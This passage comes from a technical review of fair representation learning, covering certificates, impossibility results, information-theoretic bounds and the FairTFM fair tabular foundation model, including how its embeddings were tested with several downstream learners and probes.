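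The certificates range from 0.12 to 0.73 because the team chose different representations for different tasks and limits. Each representation has one certificate, which applies to all five labels. The representation chosen for heart conditions had a measured gap of at most 0.20, but its certificate only rules out gaps above 0.73 for another consumer's classifier. Where the certificate was 0.12, the predictions were only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

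At the 0.20 limit, sIPM was more accurate than FARE on three tasks, by up to 3.9 points, but none of its representations met the limit on the other two. Only FARE met the 0.05 limit on all five tasks.

A producer could not repeat this selection for a truly unknown task, because measuring the gap requires a classifier trained on the consumer's label. The certificate is the only one of these figures the producer would have before release.

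### What the impossibility results allow to vary

In the abstract of their 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues call the search for generic fair representations "basically a futile effort". But their result on demographic parity depends on a change of population, so it does not explain the TransFair results, where all the tasks on a dataset use the same people and only the label changes.

Their theorem on equalized odds does cover a change of label alone. It considers two labels on one population, where the groups differ in their rate of positive cases for at least one label. No representation can then do all of the following:

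- allow a perfect predictor of the first label and a perfect predictor of the second
- guarantee that every possible classifier satisfies equalized odds for the first label
- guarantee the same for the second label

The only exception is when one label is simply the reverse of the other, a trivial case that the paper overlooks.

The proof uses each label's perfect predictor as a classifier for the other label. Suppose 50% of men and 30% of women have a high income, 80% of each sex have a job, and everyone with a high income has a job. If the representation allows perfect prediction of income, a consumer asked to predict employment can use the income predictor instead. That predictor accepts 62.5% of employed men and 37.5% of employed women, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.25. In general, if both predictors satisfy equalized odds, the four combinations of the two labels have the same relative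 sizes in both groups. Each combination is then equally common in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that the groups' rates differ.

The theorem is about malicious consumers. A consumer who only wants accuracy would use the perfect predictor of the correct label, which has an equalized odds gap of zero. Real representations also never allow perfect prediction, so the theorem leaves open how close a producer can get to fairness on several tasks at once.

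### Guarantees for labels the representation predicts well

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, gave a partial answer to this. They describe a representation by two numbers, both based on the best possible predictors:

α = 2 × (balanced accuracy at predicting the sensitive attribute) − 1

β = 2 − 2 × (balanced accuracy at predicting the label)

The first number, α, is the familiar limit on the demographic parity gap. The limits on six other measures, including equal opportunity and equalized odds, depend on both numbers and on the groups' base rates. Each of the seven measures is at most a constant times the larger of α and β. A producer who has hidden the sensitive attribute can therefore also promise approximately equal error rates, but only for labels that the representation predicts well. If the groups' base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero.

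The earlier loan example, in which the same value marked repayers in one group and defaulters in the other, shows why β matters. In that example, α was 0 but β was 1 with groups of equal size, so the result guarantees nothing about error rates.

Shen and colleagues argue that this restriction matters little because nobody is likely to use a classifier that can't be accurate. That seems too optimistic, since a lender may profit from a model only slightly better than guessing. β is also likely to be large for weakly related tasks, on which the TransFair encoders did badly.

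They tested the idea by training encoders without task labels, using reconstruction and a penalty on differences between the groups' distributions. On Adult, a large neural network's balanced accuracy at predicting sex fell from 84.6% with reconstruction alone to 57.3% with the penalty. For income, a label not used to train the encoder, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.177 to 0.029 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.096 to 0.038. But the calculated limit on the equal opportunity gap was 1, the largest possible value, so it guaranteed nothing. The limits were also estimates, because the team used trained networks in place of the best possible predictors.

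A test on photographs covered more tasks. The team trained an encoder to recognise individual people while hiding their gender, then used its output to predict facial attributes in a different dataset, CelebA. For each of the ten attributes that the networks predicted best, the demographic parity gap was smaller than with an ordinary face encoder. The gap fell from 0.133 to 0.098 for eyeglasses and from 0.889 to 0.511 for lipstick. For nine of the ten, balanced accuracy either rose or fell by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that fairness can carry over to unknown tasks when the encoder does not depend on a single proxy label, although a gap of 0.511 is still very large.

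### How much accuracy is possible

Even a perfect encoder can't keep every label equally predictable. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S)

I is mutual information, and H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the sensitive attribute. Z cannot contain more information about Y than Z and S contain together. If Z contains no information about S, it contains at most H(Y | S) of information about Y.

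The same encoder may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on one task and make the representation useless for another. On Adult, the uncertainty about income is about 0.79 bits, and about 0.76 bits remain once sex is known, so the limit barely matters. For a label that sex determines completely, the limit is zero. Using the inequality to compare tasks goes beyond the paper, which treats one label at a time. In the test by Shen and colleagues, balanced accuracy at predicting income on Adult fell from 81.1% to 68.1%, a much larger loss than the limit requires.

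Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the sensitive attribute determines the training label. They removed all photographs of women without blond hair and men with blond hair from CelebA's training data, then trained six bias removal methods to predict hair colour. None removed information about sex effectively. On a balanced test set, their accuracy was between 63.2% and 66.8%, compared with 66.1% for an ordinary network. If a proxy label is this closely tied to the sensitive attribute, methods trained on it may not remove the attribute at all, and the representation used for later tasks would still contain it.

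### Learning from several tasks, or one at a time

A producer who has labels for many tasks could use all of them. Oneto, Donini and colleagues do this with linear models in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations with Theoretical Guarantees*, requiring the two groups to have the same average representation on every training task. If new tasks are drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, their theorem bounds the difference between the group averages, on average across new tasks.

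The limit is weak unless the producer has very many tasks. One of its terms is 96 × ln(8r²/δ) / T, where r is at most the number of features, δ is the permitted chance of error and T is the number of training tasks. The squared difference it limits can never exceed 4, yet with ten features and 95% confidence, this term alone is above 1 until there are more than 900 tasks. As with other linear methods, a random forest can still tell the groups apart when their averages are equal.

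By contrast, Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* that a separate representation for each task may be better if retraining an encoder takes little compute, because the gain in accuracy can outweigh the benefit of transfer. This makes sense for a company whose teams share their labels, but it would not suit a credit bureau that never sees the banks' repayment records.

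Releasing several representations of the same people creates another risk. Lechner and colleagues proved that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair alone but allow the greatest possible unfairness when combined, as the two features in the earlier four-point example do. A producer who makes one representation per task would therefore have to certify every combination a consumer could obtain.

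### When the learner changes too

TransFair used only one downstream learner, a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Pouget and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest studying how encoders interact with different types of downstream model. The tests of FARE have a similar gap, since Jovanović and colleagues compared several learners on predicting income in California but not on the five unseen Health tasks.

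The face experiment suggests that the effect of changing the learner depends on the task. Logistic regression predicted gender from the representation with a balanced accuracy of only 52.6%, while deep networks reached about 75%. The network trained to predict lipstick had a gap of 0.511, which means its lipstick predictions identify gender about as accurately as those deep networks did. A logistic regression trained to predict lipstick might have had a much smaller gap, but Shen and colleagues did not train one. For eyeglasses, where even the deep network's gap was below 0.1, changing the learner would probably have mattered less.

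## Embeddings from a pretrained tabular model, tested with three learners

Most of the encoders described so far hide one sensitive attribute in one dataset, so a producer who wants to hide a different attribute has to train a new encoder. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a single encoder, FairTFM, that uses the table the user gives it to learn which attribute to hide. They then trained three types of classifier on its output: logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Kenfack had also led the 2021 test with logistic regression and random forests.

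### How a tabular foundation model predicts

Unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns from one dataset, a tabular foundation model learns from a huge number of datasets in advance, and its weights then stay fixed. To make predictions for a new dataset, the user supplies labelled rows (the context) and unlabelled rows (the queries). The model predicts the missing labels in one pass through the network.

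The best-known model of this kind is TabPFN. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained it on about 100 million synthetic datasets (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, 2025). A program makes each dataset by drawing a random graph of causes and effects, feeding random noise through it, and using some nodes as features and another as the label. It then hides some of the labels for the network to predict. Since every dataset follows different rules, the network has to learn a general way of predicting from labelled examples.

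TabPFN stores a separate list of numbers for each cell of the table. In every layer, a cell first takes in information from the other cells in its row, then from the same column in other rows. Query rows can use the context rows but not each other. On datasets with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest other methods tuned for four hours. The numbers it computes for a row can also serve as an embedding, a representation that another classifier can use as input.

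People already use these models for consequential predictions. *TabPFN-3* (2026) counts 98 published uses in healthcare and the life sciences. But a user who never trains the model cannot impose a fairness constraint during training, and the standard models are not especially fair without one. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) found in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* that TabPFN was usually more accurate than logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network, but not consistently fairer. In one test on Adult, they removed most of the women with long working hours from the context. TabPFN's demographic parity gap, averaged over race and sex, was then 0.23, compared with 0.16 for a random forest trained on the same data.

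### Pretraining with a random sensitive attribute

Few real datasets record sensitive attributes, so FairTFM also learns from synthetic ones. For each dataset, the training program removes one feature at random and treats it as the sensitive attribute, S. If the feature is continuous, the program divides its values into groups of random sizes. The encoder receives the label and S for the context rows, but neither for the query rows.

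Two small networks then read the query embeddings. One predicts the label and the other predicts S. The training loss is

L = (loss in predicting the label) + λ × (loss in predicting S)

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to hide S from the second network, as in earlier adversarial methods. A larger λ gives this goal more weight.

The feature that plays the role of S changes from one dataset to the next, so the encoder can't learn to hide any particular column. It has to infer from the context which information is associated with S and keep that information out of the query embeddings. A bank that wants to hide sex or age includes that attribute for its past customers in the context, but doesn't need it for new applicants.

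This would not fully solve the credit bureau's problem. The context also contains labels, so the bureau would need the bank's repayment records to make embeddings the same way. FairTFM uses one encoder for many tasks but produces separate embeddings for each task.

The adversary's task is also harder than in LAFTR, because one network has to detect every attribute in every dataset. Kenfack and colleagues consider using a single network an advantage, since training a new adversary for each dataset would be slow. But an adversary fitted to one dataset might find information that a general one misses.

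### FairTFM's own predictions

The main experiment tested FairTFM's own label predictions on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, combining five labels, three sensitive attributes and eight states. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.098 |
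| Random forest | 74.5% | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.116 | 0.144 | 0.097 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 0.107 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| FairPFN | 69.0% | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.077 | 0.098 | 0.065 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 0.063 | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.025 |

FairTFM's gaps were 32–75% smaller than those of TabPFN 2.5. The paper reports an accuracy loss of 2–11%, but the 2% comes from a comparison with XGBoost. Compared with TabPFN 2.5, FairTFM's accuracy was 5–11% lower, or about four to eight percentage points. With λ = 0.7, FairTFM was about as accurate as logistic regression and clearly fairer.

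FairPFN, an earlier model with a different goal, learns from synthetic data to remove the causal effects of a protected attribute (*FairPFN*, 2025). It had the smallest demographic parity gap in the table but ranked people least accurately, and it has no setting for trading fairness against accuracy.

FairTFM also did well on 12 tasks from other datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. At λ = 25, its average demographic parity gap was 0.011, compared with 0.097 for TabPFN 2.5, but its accuracy was lower, at 70.8% compared with 79.3%. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.10 for the 0.011 average, and at least one of those two numbers must be wrong. Gaps can't be negative, so an average of 0.011 limits the standard deviation to about 0.07, even if it was calculated over all 36 combinations of task and random seed.

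### Three learners on Alabama incomes

Kenfack and colleagues tested the embeddings on one label in one state, whether people in Alabama earned more than $50,000. They used sex, race and age in turn as the sensitive attribute, with three random seeds for each. They trained each of the three learners on the raw data, on FairTFM embeddings, and on the output of two methods from the Fairlearn library, Correlation Remover (the linear method) and LFR (the 2013 prototype method). They tried a range of strengths for both Fairlearn methods.

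The results appear only as curves of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness:

- With XGBoost, FairTFM gave competitive combinations and did better than LFR throughout when sex was the sensitive attribute. Correlation Remover made predictions much less fair than the raw data did. Results for race and age were similar.
- With random forests, FairTFM was again competitive, and the team describes the overall pattern as similar.
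- With logistic regression, FairTFM was competitive too. Correlation Remover worked best with this learner, because it removes only linear correlation.

FairTFM's advantage therefore did not depend on one type of classifier, although its encoder had never trained on real data. But the curves, like the charts for FARE, show only each method's best results. They do not show how much the gap changes when a consumer switches learners on the same embeddings.

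The comparison also leaves out stronger competitors. LFR dates from 2013, and Fairlearn's version uses two prototypes by default. With that setting, each person's representation is two numbers that add up to one, which leaves little for a classifier to use. The paper does not give the number of prototypes. It also has no downstream results for LAFTR, FCRL or FARE. Downstream results for embeddings from the same network without the adversary are missing too, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from hiding S.

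### How badly Correlation Remover can fail

An earlier study by three of the same researchers gives figures for Correlation Remover's failure. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN as the downstream classifier on the same Alabama income task, with sex as the sensitive attribute:

| Treatment | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | TabPFN's accuracy at predicting sex |
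|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 0.142 | 0.055 | 77.2% |
| Correlation Remover | 81.4% | 0.268 | 0.274 | 100% |
| Context limited to people whose sex is hard to predict | 80.1% | 0.089 | 0.033 | 51.3% |

Correlation Remover nearly doubled the demographic parity gap and made the equal opportunity gap five times as large. TabPFN had learned to detect the sex-dependent shift that the method adds to each record. Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* guide recommends the method mainly for linear models.

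After this treatment, TabPFN could identify the sensitive attribute perfectly on all eight datasets in the study, but this leakage did not always make its accuracy-driven decisions less fair. The demographic parity gap nearly doubled on the income task, more than doubled on three other datasets and hardly changed on another three. On the eighth, a table of facial attributes, it fell slightly, from 0.145 to 0.132.

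Applying Correlation Remover only to the context rows worked better. TabPFN's accuracy at predicting sex fell to 53.8%, and its income predictions became fairer than with no treatment. The method in the last row of the table also changes only the context. A separate classifier predicts each person's sex, and TabPFN then learns only from people for whom both sexes remain plausible. Both approaches can help a company that runs TabPFN itself, but neither hides sex from a malicious consumer, because the query rows are unchanged and anyone who trains on ordinary data can still predict sex from them.

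### Training rows and new rows may not match

The downstream test of FairTFM has a technical problem common to embeddings from tabular foundation models. Context rows enter the network with their labels, while query rows have only a placeholder. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025), in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, found that the two kinds of embedding are therefore not comparable. To fix this, they split the labelled rows into several parts and embedded each part as queries, using the others as context. A linear model trained on the resulting embeddings was about as accurate as TabPFN itself.

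Kenfack and colleagues computed the training and test embeddings in a single pass, with the training rows as context. The three learners therefore seem to have trained on embeddings made with each person's income and S, but predicted from embeddings made without either. This could distort accuracy and fairness. It could also distort the comparison between learners, since trees may pick up traces of the label that a linear model misses.

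Another solution would be to give every row the same dummy label. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) reports that TabPFN embeddings made this way worked better as input for other predictors, such as XGBoost. The producer would also no longer need the consumer's labels, but the FairTFM experiments did not include this approach.

The mismatch also matters for privacy. The gradient reversal layer acts only on query embeddings. Context rows have S as an input, and no term in the training loss directly penalises information about S in their embeddings. A producer who released embeddings of the training rows would need to test them separately.

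### What the probes found

To check whether the query embeddings hid S, the team trained probes to predict it and measured their AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over sex, race and age, the AUC was 0.783 on the raw data and 0.746 on embeddings from the same type of network without the adversary. With the adversary at λ = 25, it fell to 0.542. The paper calls these probes linear, but its method description names XGBoost. If that description is right, the result is stronger evidence that S was hidden than a linear probe would have given, because XGBoost can detect nonlinear patterns.

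Some information remained. An AUC of 0.542 means that some cut-off on the probe's score accepts the groups at rates that differ by at least 0.04 on average. That difference is small, but the probes had little data. They trained on 80% of the test set's embeddings, and the test set is only a fifth of each dataset. The survey datasets in the paper have at most about 12,000 rows, so each probe learned from fewer than 2,000 people. A consumer with more data, or with TabPFN, might recover more.

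The embeddings also kept most of the information about income at a weaker setting (λ = 0.7). The AUC for predicting income was 0.805, compared with 0.834 on the raw data.

The probes do not match the paper's own definition of a fair representation, which requires the embedding to be independent of S among people with the same label. This condition corresponds to equalized odds. It allows some information about S when the groups have different incomes, because income itself then helps to predict S. He, Li and colleagues show that the true label alone gives an AUC of

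½ + ½ × |difference between the groups' rates of positive labels|

On Adult, this is about 0.60 for sex. An embedding that revealed everyone's income but nothing more about their sex would meet the definition, yet a probe would still predict sex better than chance.

An overall probe can also miss group information that remains among people with the same label. In the earlier loan example, the same value marked repayers in one group and defaulters in the other. An overall probe would have an AUC of 0.5, although anyone who knew a person's label could identify their group from that value. He, Li and colleagues found less extreme cases in photographs of faces. After linear erasure, embeddings from all four image models they tested still contained information about the sensitive attribute among people with the same label. Probing people with high incomes separately from people with low incomes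 would have tested FairTFM's definition directly.

### Training each classifier under a fairness constraint

A consumer who controls training could skip the embeddings and constrain the classifier itself. The team compared FairTFM with one such method, exponentiated gradient (Agarwal et al., 2018). It first trains a classifier as usual and measures its gap. If the classifier accepts too many men relative to women, the method raises the training penalty for accepting a man, lowers it for accepting a woman, and trains the same type of classifier again. It repeats this many times, increasing the penalty exponentially while the gap remains too large. The final model is a mixture that picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision.

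Exponentiated gradient works with any learner that can give some examples more weight than others, so it is also model-agnostic in a sense. But each consumer has to run it and needs to know S for the training data.

On the Alabama income task, the team applied it to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, and compared these classifiers with FairTFM's own predictions. For sex, FairTFM matched or beat the constrained classifiers on equalized odds and equal opportunity, and was competitive on demographic parity. For race, every method had larger gaps, and FairTFM was most competitive at the fairer end of the range. For age, the constrained classifiers did better on equalized odds and equal opportunity, and FairTFM was competitive only on demographic parity.

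FairTFM looked better when the team measured performance by AUC, but this comparison is less useful for a bank that only needs yes-or-no decisions. On the 12 tasks from other datasets, exponentiated gradient lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 78.0% to about 77.7%. AUC probably fell because a mixture of yes-or-no decisions ranks people only coarsely. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 kept an AUC of 0.803, but its accuracy was 75.2%.

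The constrained classifiers may also be able to do better than these results suggest. The team varied the permitted gap from 0.01 to 0.90, but this had almost no effect. When they constrained XGBoost for demographic parity, its average gap was 0.068 at the strictest setting and 0.066 at the loosest. A limit of 0.90 should have left the gap near its original value of 0.100, so the setting apparently did not control the constraint as intended.

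### A small model without a certificate

FairTFM is a small trial of the idea. Its network follows *nanoTabPFN* (2025), a version of TabPFN with fewer than 500 lines of code, meant mainly for teaching and quick experiments. A six-layer nanoTabPFN in *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) has about 3.7 million parameters. The FairTFM team trained their model on 300,000 synthetic datasets, each with only 150 rows and six features, compared with about 100 million datasets for TabPFN. They expect larger models to give better combinations of fairness and accuracy, but have not yet trained one. They also acknowledge that randomly chosen synthetic features may not behave like real sensitive attributes.

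FairTFM has no certificate, and the method behind FARE's certificates would not work for it because that method needs a finite set of possible outputs. The embeddings also depend on the context. If a bank adds a new year of customers to the context, every applicant's embedding can change, so earlier tests of how well the embeddings hide S may no longer apply.
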